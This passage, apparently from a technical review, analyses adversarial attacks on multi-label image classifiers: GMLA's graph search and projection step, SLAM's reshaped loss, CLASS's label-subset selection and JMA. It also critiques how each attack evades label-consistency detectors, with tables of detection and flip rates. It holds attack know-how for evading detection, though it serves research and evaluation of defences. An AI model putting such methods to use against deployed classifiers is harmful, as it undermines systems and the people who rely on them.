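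The search pseudo-code, essentially the same in both papers, applies this extra rule, because its downward pass removes the target's present children. The detector probably applied it in 2022 as well, although the definition omits it. In the 2022 experiments, the target was a random present label. On a single-object Pascal VOC image, at least one in six present labels is the top of a tree, and removing only that label breaks no stated rule. Since at least 60% of the images have a single object, a detector with only the stated rule should miss at least about 10% of MLA-C attacks. The actual detector missed 5.1% on ML-GCN. The 10% estimate assumes that abstract labels were as likely to be targets as ordinary ones.

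Read literally, the pseudo-code also contains a counting error. It keeps a parent only if at least two of its present children are not yet on the removal list, but it never puts the target itself on that list. This works for "wheeled vehicle", where "bicycle" and "motor vehicle" both count. One level up, if "wheeled vehicle" is already on the list, only "craft" counts, so the search removes "vehicle" even though there is a boat in the picture. If the targets are "cat" and "dog", both still count as present, so the search keeps "carnivore" even though no carnivore is left. Putting the targets on the list at the start, and keeping a parent if at least one present child is not on it, would fix both cases. The program behind the published results may not have had this error.

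The search is also suited only to removing labels, because it follows only labels that are present. If an attacker wants to add "car" to a picture without vehicles, the search finds no parent labels to change, so the resulting prediction includes "car" but not "vehicle".

### Holding the other labels with a penalty or a projection

The 2022 preprint tests two ways of attacking Ψ, both using PGD. GMLAα increases the loss on Ψ and ignores all other labels, as MLA-U does for Ω. GMLAβ adds MLA-C's penalty for changing the labels outside Ψ.

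The 2024 version replaces the penalty with a constraint. Write Ψ̄ for the labels outside Ψ. The attack solves

maximise L(x + e, Ψ) subject to L(x + e, Ψ̄) = L(x, Ψ̄) and ‖e‖_p ≤ ε.

Unlike MLA-C's penalty, the constraint only asks for the total loss on the other labels to stay where it is. Let g_Ψ and g_Ψ̄ be the gradients of the two losses. To first order, the total stays the same if g_Ψ̄ · e = 0, so the attack projects its step onto the directions perpendicular to g_Ψ̄:

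P = I − g_Ψ̄ g_Ψ̄ᵀ / ‖g_Ψ̄‖².

Suppose both gradients have length one and their cosine is 0.8, so raising the target loss also raises the loss on the other labels. The projected gradient g_Ψ − 0.8 g_Ψ̄ has length 0.6. A step along it raises the target loss 60% as much as an unconstrained step of the same Euclidean length. An MLA-C step raises it only 32% as much, as in the earlier two-label example.

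The actual attack uses an ∞-norm budget, and there the calculation is less clean. The step is

e = ε · Pν / ‖Pν‖_∞, where ν = sign(g_Ψ).

The formula projects the signs and then rescales the result until its largest entry equals ε. If the projection leaves one entry much larger than the rest, the other pixel values change by only part of what the budget allows. The exact solution of the linearised problem would change almost every pixel value by the full ε, so the formula is best treated as an approximation to that solution that takes little compute. AutoPGD then adds momentum and clips the result to the budget, which can disturb the perpendicularity again.

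A more basic limitation is that the constraint applies to the summed loss of the held labels, not to each label's loss. A held label that is present with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and it flips when the loss reaches 0.69. If 100 absent labels meanwhile fall from a probability of 0.01 to 0.004, their combined loss drops by 0.60, which offsets the increase of 0.59, so the label flips without raising the total. With thousands of held labels, many such offsets are possible. The constraint also lacks the effect of MLA-C's penalty, which pushes a label back when it has drifted towards its threshold.

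### The gradient conflict on OpenImages

Mahmood and Elhamifar introduced the projection because the target gradient and the gradient for the other labels opposed each other on OpenImages. When the constraint replaced the added loss, the cosines between the two gradients moved from strongly negative towards zero with one, three and five target labels.

The attack uses the projection only when the cosine between the two gradients is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise it scales both gradients to length one, so that the gradient for thousands of held labels can't outweigh the one for a few targets, and takes the same kind of step as MLA-C. In tests with six thresholds from −0.95 to −0.70, consistent success levelled off once τ reached −0.8. Mahmood and Elhamifar infer from this that most pairs of gradients have a cosine of −0.8 or lower. At a cosine of −0.8, the projection keeps 60% of the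 first-order gain, and at −0.95 it keeps 31%.

Raising the threshold, which makes the attack use the projection more often, also flipped more of the labels that should have stayed fixed. This fits the geometry, since the projected step is only meant to keep the total loss on those labels constant, while the alternative step lowers it. The researchers chose τ = −0.85 for OpenImages.

The printed formula for these cosines compares the gradients of the two losses. Under that formula, a value of −0.85 would mean that raising the target loss lowers the loss on the other labels, which would help the attacker. The argument that the two goals conflict works if the target gradient carries the minus sign it has in MLA-C's objective, and the researchers presumably meant this.

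### Detection rates in 2022

In the 2022 experiments, each attack targeted one randomly chosen label among those present in each image, with ε = 0.004, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Even so, the attacks flipped the targeted label on 87% to 100% of images.

The detection rate is the share of these successful attacks that a check catches. The local check covers only the part of the graph around the target, which assumes that the defender knows where to look. The global check covers the whole graph. The table gives the global check's detection rate as a percentage.

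| Model and dataset | MLA-U | MLA-C | GMLAα | GMLAβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, Pascal VOC | 71.9 | 94.9 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 95.2 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 0.0 |
| ASL, Pascal VOC | 36.9 | 91.5 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 58.9 | 88.3 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Binary relevance, Pascal VOC | 42.6 | 91.9 | 43.9 | 0.0 |
| Binary relevance, NUS-WIDE | 79.5 | 85.8 | 63.5 | 0.0 |

The local and global checks both detect nearly all MLA-C attacks, as expected from the attack's objective. They detect exactly the same share, so the contradictions are all next to the target.

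The two checks gave very different results for MLA-U. On ML-GCN with NUS-WIDE, the local check caught 44.1% of its attacks and the global check caught 95.2%. About half of the successful attacks therefore produced contradictions only in parts of the graph that the local check doesn't cover. This would be expected if the target's score shares features with many semantically unrelated labels. MLA-U was also easier to detect on ML-GCN than on the other two models, which Mahmood and Elhamifar attribute to ML-GCN learning label relations explicitly.

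GMLAα shows that choosing the right target set is not enough to avoid detection. On Pascal VOC with ASL and with binary relevance, the global check detected it about as often as MLA-U or slightly more often, although the preprint describes the detection rates of GMLA attacks as significantly lower in all cases. The local check detected it in only about 1% of cases on those models, so the labels around the target changed together as intended. In one photograph, the attack removed "boat" and its parents, but it also removed "person" and left "organism" on.

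GMLAβ avoids both problems and went undetected in every test. It flipped its target on 93% to 100% of images with these lists of 35 and 116 labels, so a plain penalty was enough to keep the other labels unchanged. Any benefit from the projection would have to appear on longer lists.

### Consistent success in 2024

The 2024 experiments use ε = 0.01 and measure three rates. The naive fooling rate is the share of attacked images on which every target flips. The semantic fooling rate, called consistent success here, counts only those images whose final predictions also satisfy the graph. The non-target flip rate is the share of labels outside Ψ that flip, averaged over the images on which the attack succeeded. Because flips inside Ψ are excluded, removing "vehicle" with "bicycle" neither raises nor lowers this rate for MLA-U.

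The next table gives consistent success for one target label, with the non-target flip rate in brackets, both in percent.

| Model and dataset | MLA-U | MLA-C | GMLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, Pascal VOC | 75.5 (4.9) | 68.9 (3.0) | 99.4 (2.7) |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 43.5 (1.5) | 27.4 (0.4) | 95.8 (0.5) |
| ASL, Pascal VOC | 52.8 (4.6) | 39.7 (2.3) | 98.8 (2.2) |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 50.0 (2.0) | 35.5 (0.7) | 96.1 (0.8) |
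| ML-Decoder, Pascal VOC | 66.2 (5.3) | 50.6 (2.7) | 96.2 (2.7) |
| ML-Decoder, NUS-WIDE | 56.4 (4.1) | 30.4 (1.0) | 84.9 (1.1) |

GMLA has the highest consistent success on every model and dataset, with little or no loss of naive success. On ML-GCN with NUS-WIDE, GMLA flipped the target on 99.2% of images, compared with 99.7% for MLA-U and 96.4% for MLA-C. The gap between GMLA and MLA-C is widest on ML-Decoder with NUS-WIDE, where GMLA flipped the target on 95.1% of images and MLA-C on 73.6%. This supports the idea that related labels are easier to flip together than separately. MLA-LP, the linear-programming attack, never exceeded 6.7% consistent success.

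GMLA's advantage holds for larger target sets. With three target labels, its consistent success was between 81.5% and 98.4%, while MLA-U reached at most 71.4% and MLA-C at most 62.8%. Results varied a lot with the choice of targets, especially for the baselines. On NUS-WIDE with ML-Decoder, Mahmood and Elhamifar report 25.5% for MLA-C, with a standard deviation of 26.5 points.

GMLA is no better than MLA-C at leaving unrelated labels unchanged, with nearly equal non-target flip rates in every row. On NUS-WIDE with ML-GCN, both flipped an average of about 0.5 unrelated labels per image, compared with about 1.7 for MLA-U.

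The search for Ψ can also be combined with ML-DeepFool, which solves a linear equation for all labels at once. On Pascal VOC, the combination mostly failed to converge when the attack had to control every label. Among the attacks that succeeded with a small enough perturbation, those aimed at Ψ produced consistent predictions more often than those aimed only at Ω.

### Thousands of labels

On OpenImages, Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked the ASL model with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.05, five times their usual one and about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. They drew 100 random target sets of each size. MLA-C's success fell steeply as the target sets got larger.

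Their ablation is the most informative experiment in the two papers because it separates the effect of the graph search from that of the projection. It compares GMLA with GMLAα and GMLAβ, which attack the same Ψ without projecting. Each cell gives the consistent success rate, followed by the non-target flip rate in brackets, both in percent.

| Target labels | GMLAα (others ignored) | GMLAβ (penalty) | GMLA (projection) |
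|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 (0.53) | 90.9 (0.30) | 99.6 (0.32) |
| 2 | 77.9 (0.65) | 46.6 (0.21) | 93.8 (0.16) |
| 3 | 87.6 (0.77) | 19.5 (0.05) | 87.6 (0.21) |
| 4 | 80.1 (0.78) | 13.1 (0.03) | 80.1 (0.11) |
| 5 | 82.1 (0.88) | 8.8 (0.02) | 82.0 (0.06) |

The penalty that worked well on Pascal VOC and NUS-WIDE performs poorly here. With five targets, GMLAβ flips all of them on only 10.1% of images, even counting inconsistent results. Its low non-target flip rates come from those few successes.

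Compared with GMLAα, which ignores the labels outside Ψ, the projection reduces the number of flipped labels that should have stayed fixed, but it makes the predictions more consistent only with two targets. There are 9,600 labels, so with five targets, a rate of 0.88% is about 84 flipped labels per image, and 0.06% is about 6. With one target, GMLA still flips about 31 labels that should have stayed fixed.

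Many images stay consistent despite dozens of stray flips because most labels lie outside the 600-class hierarchy, where a flip can't break any recorded relation. The choice of targets also helps, since half of each target set came from the bottom of the hierarchy and the rest from outside it. If half of one was rounded down to zero, every single-label target came from outside the hierarchy, and Ψ contained only the target. That would explain why even GMLAα scored 99.7% with one target and much less with two. The consistency figures on OpenImages are therefore much weaker evidence than the drop in stray flips.

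### The attack and the check share a graph

In both papers, the attacker derives Ψ, the set of labels to flip, from the same graph that the consistency check later uses. If the clean predictions satisfy the graph and the attack flips exactly the labels in Ψ, the check finds no inconsistency. The detection rate is then zero by construction, and the experiment only measures whether the perturbation can flip every label in Ψ without changing the others.

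The result is still useful because it shows that a small perturbation can control six labels in one branch without disturbing the others. But it doesn't measure how well GMLA would evade detection by a defender who chose the label relations independently. Such a defender might count a bus as a vehicle, use ConceptNet instead of WordNet, or flag labels that rarely occur together. A fairer test would build Ψ from one graph and check the predictions against another.

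The zero detection rates in 2022 also depend on the clean images. GMLAβ is designed to leave predictions outside Ψ unchanged, so an existing contradiction there would normally remain after the attack and trigger the global check. The lack of detections suggests that the clean predictions had no contradictions, or that the researchers excluded images with contradictory predictions. The detection rates therefore don't include false alarms.

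An attack can also keep the predicted labels consistent while changing labels unrelated to its target. On Pascal VOC with ML-GCN, GMLA flipped 2.7% of the labels outside Ψ, or 0.8 to 0.9 labels per image, yet 99.4% of its attacks were both successful and consistent. The inconsistent images are far too few to account for all those flips, so many images must have passed the consistency check with unrelated labels changed. Some such changes are consistent under any of the rules. For example, "person" can be added to the predictions for a picture of a dog because "organism" is already present. An attacker who wanted to remove only the "bicycle" label would still count such a change as a failure.

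### A baseline that changed between papers

The 2022 and 2024 results for the same attacks do not agree. The table gives the percentage of attacked images on which a one-label attack succeeded and left the whole graph consistent.

| Model and dataset | MLA-U, 2022 | MLA-U, 2024 | MLA-C, 2022 | MLA-C, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, Pascal VOC | 28.1 | 75.5 | 5.1 | 68.9 |
| ML-GCN, NUS-WIDE | 4.8 | 43.5 | 15.5 | 27.4 |
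| ASL, Pascal VOC | 54.4 | 52.8 | 7.4 | 39.7 |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 40.9 | 50.0 | 11.4 | 35.5 |

MLA-C improved in every row, with the largest gain on Pascal VOC with ML-GCN, from 5.1% to 68.9%. The datasets, the number of labels and the descriptions of the training are the same. The known differences are that the budget rose from 0.004 to 0.01, AutoPGD replaced PGD, and the 2024 figures are averages over target classes instead of results for one randomly chosen label present in each image.

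The budget and the optimiser are unlikely causes. MLA-C already flipped its target on 99.1% of images in 2022, so its success rate had little room to rise. MLA-C is designed to keep "wheeled vehicle" while removing "bicycle", so a stronger attack should do this better and therefore be less consistent. A larger budget could make MLA-U more consistent, since it may push the parent labels across their thresholds together with the target, but MLA-C's penalty works against that.

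Unlike random selection, averaging over classes gives "boat" as much weight as "person", which could shift the result somewhat. However, removing a single present label is consistent only if the label has no present children and something else accounts for its parent. This should be uncommon for most classes, since images have 1.4 labels on average. The spread between classes is also too small for this weighting to be a convincing explanation. For three-label attacks in 2024, MLA-C averaged 62.8% with a standard deviation of 21.8 points, so 5.1% would be an extreme value.

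A fourth difference may be in what "target" means. The 2024 definition lets an attack turn on absent labels, and most labels are absent from any image. Adding "boat" to a picture without one breaks neither of the two stated rules, even if "craft" stays absent. If the averages include such attacks, and the 2024 check applies only the stated rules, MLA-C would score much higher than before. But then GMLA's 99.4% would be hard to explain, since the search as printed can't find the child label that an added abstract label such as "craft" needs. Mahmood and Elhamifar do not cite the preprint or discuss the change.

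The known differences therefore do not explain the jump, so the size of GMLA's advantage is uncertain. On Pascal VOC with ML-GCN, its lead over MLA-U was 72 points in 2022 (for GMLAβ) and 24 points in 2024. The baselines also changed order on NUS-WIDE with ML-GCN, where MLA-C was ahead of MLA-U in 2022 and behind it in 2024. In both papers, an attack on Ψ that also holds the other labels fixed beats both baselines.

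### A test by other researchers

*JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) provides some outside evidence by comparing the 2024 version of GMLA with the paper's own attack, also called JMA. The JMA attack computes a separate gradient for each label's score, then looks for the shortest perturbation, in Euclidean length, that to first order puts every score on the desired side of its threshold. It has one constraint per label, whereas GMLA has a single constraint for all the held labels together.

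This measure of success is much stricter than either fooling rate, because an attack succeeds only if all 20 Pascal VOC 2012 labels match the request. When the request was to flip five random labels, JMA succeeded on 95% of images and ML-CW, the attack adapted from Carlini and Wagner, on 90%. GMLA and MLA-LP never succeeded. When the requests were easier, with about two flips on average to reach a label combination found in the training data, JMA and ML-CW always succeeded, and GMLA still did much worse.

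The comparison puts GMLA at a disadvantage. Without the added abstract labels, there is hardly any consistency to preserve, and most of the five randomly chosen labels are absent, so the attack has to add them. Still, the result agrees with GMLA's own non-target flip rates. An attack that changes almost one unrelated label per image will often miss an exact target, even if it reliably flips the labels it aims at.

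An attacker could combine the two methods by using the search for Ψ to choose a consistent set of targets for all the labels, then passing it to Tondi and colleagues' attack, which would protect each held label separately. This looks feasible for 20 or 100 labels, but on OpenImages it would take 9,600 gradients per step, compared with two for GMLA.

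## Experiments that weight labels by correlation under a small perturbation budget

An attacker who only wants to cause as many wrong labels as possible can ignore contradictions such as "bicycle" without "vehicle", but must choose which labels to target with a limited perturbation. Learned label correlations should help with this choice, because flipping two labels with aligned gradients can take little more perturbation than flipping one. In about 2022, Van Thiel tested this by comparing attacks that choose labels by confidence alone with attacks that also use correlation.

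### How attacking every label wastes the budget

Suppose 80 absent labels each have a score of −1, and their gradients have length one and are at right angles to each other. The attacker can move the image by a Euclidean distance of 3. Pushing equally on all 80 labels raises each score by 3/√80, or 0.34, which raises each confidence from 0.27 to 0.34 and flips no labels. Pushing equally on only nine labels raises each of their scores by 3/√9 = 1, so all nine reach the threshold of 0.

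Something similar happens in real classifiers. When van Thiel attacked all 80 labels of Query2Label on an MS-COCO image with ε = 0.02, most confidences rose considerably, but 14 labels ended between 0.4 and 0.5. The attack had used part of its budget on these labels without flipping any of them. On ASL, many labels also ended between 0.3 and 0.5.

The baseline attack, MI-FGSM with binary cross-entropy towards the flipped labels, also wastes perturbation budget because its loss gives the most weight to the labels furthest from flipping. An absent label with a predicted probability of 0.02 gets a weight of 0.98, and one at 0.30 gets 0.70.

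To find out whether fewer targets would give more flips, van Thiel attacked only the n labels whose confidences were closest to the threshold and varied n. With small budgets, the number of flips rose to a peak and then fell as n grew. At the peak, about 60% of the targeted labels flipped. The best number of targets differs from the number of possible flips because confidence is an imperfect guide to a label's distance from its boundary, and because alignment between boundaries also affects which labels flip.

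### Reshaping the loss with SLAM

SLAM, short for Smart Loss-function for Attacks on Multi-label models, keeps every label as a target but gives more weight to labels near the threshold. Its main ingredient is a loss that is linear in the probability. The attacker minimises 1 − p_c for an absent label and p_c for a present one. (The printed formula has p_c − 1 for absent labels, which would push them further down and must be a slip.)

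The derivative of this loss with respect to the score has magnitude p_c(1 − p_c), which is largest at the threshold. The absent labels at 0.02 and 0.30 now have weights of 0.02 and 0.21, so the label at 0.30, which is nearer the threshold, counts about ten times as much as the other.

On ASL with MS-COCO, the linear loss flipped more labels than cross-entropy at small budgets and fewer at large ones. With a large budget, distant labels are within reach, and neglecting them costs flips. SLAM therefore mixes the two losses:

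L_SLAM = w · L_BCE + (1 − w) · L_linear, where w = q · E(ε)/C.

Here E(ε) is the number of labels the attacker expects to flip at budget ε, C is the total number of labels, and q is a setting that van Thiel fixes at 0.5. The attacker estimates E(ε) by fitting a polynomial to the flip counts from trial attacks on the same classifier.

The formula for a label's weight in SLAM shows why q = 0.5 is a sensible limit. Let u be the probability that the classifier gives to its current answer for a label, so that u is 0.98 for an absent label with a predicted probability of 0.02. The label's weight is u(1 − (1 − w)u), which peaks at u = 1/(2(1 − w)). The peak is at the threshold when w = 0 and at u = 0.67 when w = 0.25. When w is 0.5 or more, the weight keeps rising with u, so the labels furthest from the threshold get the most weight, as they do under cross-entropy.

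In the tuning results, q = 0.5 gave the most flips on three of four classifiers. One of the three was ASL on NUS-WIDE, where total flips over seven budgets were 365 at q = 0.5, 329 at q = 0.25 and 320 at q = 0.75, compared with 358 for the plain cross-entropy attack. A jump this large at only one setting suggests that the figures come from different runs, so they are weak evidence for the choice of q.

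### Choosing a subset with CLASS

CLASS (Classification Landscape Attentive Subset Selection) keeps the cross-entropy loss and attacks only some of the labels. The subset has about 1.66 times as many labels as the attacker expects to flip, which follows from the 60% rule. If the attacker expects to flip more than about 48 of the 80 labels, CLASS targets every label and is identical to the baseline.

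To fill the subset, CLASS adds labels one at a time according to the score

S = γ · Z + (1 − γ) · P.

P is the label's confidence, and Z is its average learned correlation with the labels already in the subset. CLASS looks up these correlations in a matrix measured beforehand, and scales both P and Z to a maximum of 1. The setting γ determines how much correlation counts, with only confidence counting at γ = 0.

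Suppose "fork", "car" and "knife" are all absent, with scores of −1, −1.2 and −1.25, and the attacker wants a subset of two. The confidences are 0.27, 0.23 and 0.22, or 1, 0.85 and 0.81 after scaling. CLASS always starts with the most confident label, here "fork". Let the scaled correlation with "fork" be 1 for "knife" and 0 for "car". The second choice then depends on γ:

| γ | S for "car" | S for "knife" | Second label |
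|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.81 | car |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.82 | knife |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 | knife |

Suppose the scores are linear with gradients of length one, and the gradient for "fork" has a cosine of 0.8 with that for "knife" and 0 with that for "car". Flipping "fork" and "car" takes a perturbation of length 1.56. Flipping "fork" and "knife" takes only 1.25, because moving far enough to flip "knife" also flips "fork". Using correlation helps here, and a very small γ is enough because the confidences are close.

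A large γ can be harmful. If the confidence in "knife" were 0.15, flipping it would take a length of at least 1.73, and "car" would be the better partner for "fork". CLASS would choose "car" at γ = 0.05, but at γ = 0.5 it would still choose "knife", which would score 0.78 against 0.43 for "car".

With 80 labels, finding the best subset is a quadratic knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. CLASS therefore searches four levels ahead before adding each label. It expands the four best candidates at each level, compares the 256 resulting subsets, and adds the first label on the best path.

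The printed algorithm has a flaw in how it uses confidence. High confidence means that an absent label is close to its threshold but a present label is far from it. If the program follows the printed version, it starts with a present label at perhaps 0.99, which is a poor target. MS-COCO images have only about three present labels, so this matters mostly when the subset is small. Even γ = 1 doesn't entirely exclude confidence, because the first label never depends on correlation.

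### The ablation over γ

Van Thiel compared CLASS at several values of γ with the baseline, SLAM and random subsets of the same size. The budgets ranged from 5% to 100% of the amount needed for the maximum number of flips. The table gives the average number of flips over 100 random images at the smallest and third-smallest budgets.

| Classifier and dataset | ε | All labels | Random subset | CLASS, γ = 0 | CLASS, γ = 0.5 | CLASS, γ = 1 | SLAM |
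|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL, MS-COCO | 0.001 | 4.33 | 4.53 | 10.00 | 7.07 | 6.06 | 7.01 |
| ASL, MS-COCO | 0.006 | 41.71 | 41.64 | 44.06 | 40.99 | 41.08 | 43.17 |
| Query2Label, MS-COCO | 0.006 | 9.20 | 7.88 | 9.39 | 8.60 | 8.76 | 11.18 |
| Query2Label, MS-COCO | 0.024 | 29.13 | 27.28 | 30.91 | 32.93 | 32.75 | 32.06 |
| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 0.007 | 8.51 | 8.24 | 10.81 | 9.77 | 9.57 | 12.29 |
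| ASL, NUS-WIDE | 0.028 | 51.96 | 38.58 | 39.15 | 38.83 | 38.63 | 51.99 |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 0.011 | 7.09 | 6.98 | 8.83 | 8.92 | 8.77 | 11.48 |
| Query2Label, NUS-WIDE | 0.046 | 20.89 | 20.14 | 24.83 | 23.94 | 23.50 | 27.65 |
| ASL, Pascal VOC 2007 | 0.0041 | 1.16 | 1.82 | 2.26 | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.56 |
| ASL, Pascal VOC 2007 | 0.0164 | 12.15 | 11.84 | 13.22 | 11.94 | 12.06 | 12.54 |

CLASS achieved its largest relative improvement, a 131% increase in flips, on ASL with MS-COCO at ε = 0.001. All of that improvement came from choosing labels by confidence. Giving correlation half the weight reduced the number of flips from 10.00 to 7.07. Random subsets gave hardly any improvement, so attacking fewer labels helps little unless the attacker chooses them well.

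That budget is also unrealistically small. It lets each pixel value change by about a quarter of a level on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit file would normally round the perturbation away. With van Thiel's step size, the whole attack takes two or three steps. The improvement from CLASS was 53% at ε = 0.003 and 6% at ε = 0.006, which is one and a half levels.

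Correlation clearly helped on only one classifier, Query2Label on MS-COCO, which also had the strongest learned correlations. At ε = 0.024, weighting labels by confidence alone raised the count from 29.13 to 30.91, and adding correlation at the best setting, γ = 0.05, raised it to 33.70. Correlation accounts for about 60% of this improvement over the baseline. It made no clear difference at the two smaller budgets.

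The evidence for this gain is moderate. The standard deviations across images were 7.8 flips at γ = 0.05 and 9.0 at γ = 0, so the difference of 2.8 is about 2.3 times its standard error if the two sets of images were independent. The search for the best γ used steps of 0.05 and apparently the same images as the reported result, which tends to exaggerate the gain at the chosen value. However, the untuned settings γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 also beat γ = 0 at this budget, by about two flips.

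A second experiment on the same classifier, which limited the perturbation's Euclidean length, provides better support for weighting labels by correlation. With a limit of 5.6, CLASS flipped 40.15 labels with γ = 0, 43.90 with γ = 0.05 and 43.85 with γ = 1. Both differences from γ = 0 are about three times their standard error, and γ = 1 did not need tuning. At the two smallest limits, weighting by correlation again did not help.

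The results hardly change between γ = 0.05 and γ = 1, probably because most absent labels have very similar confidences. Even a small weight on correlation is enough to decide between them, as in the fork and knife example. Correlation matters more at medium budgets, probably because a small budget can flip only the few labels closest to their thresholds, while an attack with a larger budget must also target many labels with similar confidences.

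Correlation gave no useful gain on the other classifiers. The best γ for ASL on NUS-WIDE, 0.15, gave 40.42 flips at ε = 0.028, far below the 51.96 from attacking every label. Confidence poorly predicts which labels are easy to flip on that classifier, and a badly chosen subset excludes labels that the full attack would have flipped. Van Thiel attributes the lack of benefit on NUS-WIDE and Pascal VOC to the small number of label co-occurrences in those datasets.

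Van Thiel expects correlation to matter more for classifiers that learn it better, and cites the trade-off between accuracy and robustness proposed by Yang and colleagues. One positive result out of five classifiers is consistent with this but can't establish it. Some of the classifiers were also weak. The ASL models had a mean average precision of 80.1 on MS-COCO, compared with the published 86.6, and only 65.0 on Pascal VOC.

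### Whether alignment explains the gain

The improvement on Query2Label may come from choosing labels that are easy to flip in general, rather than from alignment between labels. Some labels' scores respond more steeply than others to any change in the image, and their confidences move a lot whichever label the attacker targets. These labels have high values throughout the correlation matrix, so Z favours them. A control could replace Z with each label's average movement over all attacks, ignoring which labels are already in the subset. Any remaining advantage of Z over this control would be due to the particular pairs of labels.

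Starting confidence also distorts the correlation matrix, so it could affect Z. This may be why γ = 1 beat random subsets on ASL with MS-COCO, where the measured correlations were weak.

There is also reason to expect only a small gain from an explicit correlation matrix, because an attack that adds up the labels' gradients already benefits from their alignment. Suppose three labels have equal weights and gradients of length 1. The first two gradients have a cosine of 0.8, and the third is orthogonal to both. A step of length 1 along the sum raises the first two scores by 0.84 each and the third by 0.47. These gradients are computed for the image under attack, while the matrix averages over 100 images and may be wrong for a particular one.

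SLAM uses no correlation matrix, yet it flipped more labels than CLASS did at its best γ in eight of the fifteen comparisons at the three smallest budgets. Van Thiel nevertheless judges CLASS slightly better overall. CLASS won every comparison on ASL with MS-COCO and Pascal VOC, while SLAM won every comparison on NUS-WIDE. SLAM can change which labels it prioritizes during the attack as they approach their thresholds, but CLASS chooses its subset of labels from the clean image and keeps it.

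SLAM also takes less computation to prepare. Both methods need the trial attacks for E(ε), which take roughly 300 steps for Query2Label on MS-COCO by van Thiel's formula, but CLASS also needs the correlation matrix, which takes far more computation. An attacker could instead measure the local alignment directly by computing all 80 score gradients on the image itself, which takes 80 backward passes.

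### Earlier attacks at equal budgets

The earlier multi-label attacks do not accept a fixed perturbation budget. To compare them with MI-FGSM and SLAM, van Thiel ran each one on Query2Label with MS-COCO and used its largest pixel change as the budget for those two methods. The figures are averages over 100 images.

| Earlier attack | Largest pixel change | Its flips | MI-FGSM flips | SLAM flips |
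|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLA-LP | 0.044 | 12.0 | 46.5 | 47.6 |
| ML-CW | 0.32 | 76.6 | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| ML-DeepFool | 0.99 | 8.6 | 40.8 | 43.0 |

This comparison doesn't measure the value of correlation, because CLASS targeted every label at all three budgets and was the same attack as MI-FGSM. SLAM leads MI-FGSM by at most about two flips, so most of the advantage over MLA-LP and ML-DeepFool comes from using many small gradient steps.

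The comparison is fairest for MLA-LP, which also measures a perturbation by its largest pixel change. But Zhou and colleagues built it to satisfy label constraints, and it may do badly when it can't satisfy all 80. ML-DeepFool searches for a perturbation with a small Euclidean length, so a few extreme pixels could account for its largest pixel change of 0.99. MI-FGSM could then change every pixel by that much, which allows almost any image.

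MI-FGSM flipped 40.8 labels at a budget of ε = 0.99, but 70.7 at 0.121 in the main experiment on the same classifier. Every perturbation allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one, so at 0.99 the attack must have missed much better solutions. The count also fell on ASL with NUS-WIDE, from 69.2 to 65.0 as ε rose from 0.086 to 0.144. All these counts are lower bounds on the number of labels an attacker could flip.

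### An attack that selects labels one at a time

In 2023, Ma and colleagues presented an attack with two rules for selecting labels and reported high success rates at low attack costs. The untargeted version, which succeeds if any label is wrong, attacks the label with the lowest confidence, a choice they justify by label correlation. This rule presumably applies to labels that are present, since an absent label with low confidence is far from its threshold.

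The untargeted rule would make sense without any correlation. If the scores are linear and their gradients have the same length, the label that takes the smallest perturbation to flip is always the one closest to its boundary. Correlation could still cause the low confidence, for example if a fork appears without the usual plate and knife. But the confidence already includes that effect, so the rule's success can't show that correlation adds anything beyond confidence. A test would have to compare labels with equal confidence and different correlations.

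The targeted rule builds a matrix from cosine distances between labels and targets the label most strongly correlated with the one under attack. Whether this reduces the perturbation needed depends on the direction of the flips. If the rule replaces a present label with a related absent one, as a single-label attack would, alignment between their gradients makes the replacement harder.

Such a target could still be easy to reach, because contextual bias may already have raised the most correlated absent label's score close to its threshold. It is therefore also hard to tell whether the targeted rule's gain comes from correlation or from confidence without a control that matches the candidates' starting scores.

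### Other ways of weighting labels

More recent objectives weight labels mostly by difficulty or by the attacker's goal. *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting*, by Su, Wu and Zhu, studies attacks on the k highest-ranked labels. They argue that treating all label constraints alike works badly, especially when no perturbation can satisfy them all. Their method gives the constraints different weights. It measures partial success with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two sets share divided by the number of distinct labels in the two sets combined. If the attacker wants "car", "bus" and "dog" and gets "car", "bus" and "cat", the index is 2/4.

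*SwitchPatch* (2025) gives each label a separate weight for each of three goals: making objects appear, hiding them, or causing misclassification. The weights reflect how much each label matters to the goal, not how the labels' scores move together.

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) attacks classifiers of graph nodes that can have several labels. For a label with true value y and score z, its loss is σ((2y − 1)z), averaged over nodes and labels. This is the probability of the correct answer, so it equals van Thiel's linear loss for labels that the classifier gets right. The paper gives a similar justification, that nodes the classifier gets clearly right or wrong have little effect on the gradient, which leaves more of the budget for the uncertain ones.

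Two attacks from 2024 respond more directly to alignment. The GMLA step of Mahmood and Elhamifar takes account of conflicting gradients, but only through one cosine between two summed gradients. The JMA attack of Tondi and colleagues accounts for every pair of labels. If the rows of a matrix G are the labels' score gradients, the shortest perturbation that changes linear scores by the amounts in a vector d has squared length

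dᵀ (GGᵀ)⁻¹ d.

The matrix GGᵀ contains the inner products between the gradients. For two labels, the full expression reduces to the two-label formula. The expression is a Mahalanobis distance, which treats a change in the outputs as small if a small change to the input can produce it. Tondi and colleagues report that their attack can change up to half the labels in complex multi-label problems and needs very few iterations.

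JMA requires the attacker to specify the target labels in advance, so it doesn't solve the problem that CLASS addresses. To flip as many labels as possible, the attacker would still have to search for the largest set of labels whose distance fits the budget. GASE approximates that search with distances that it updates each time it adds a label, while CLASS relies on confidences and correlations that it never updates.

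## Experiments that detect attacks by checking predicted labels against each other

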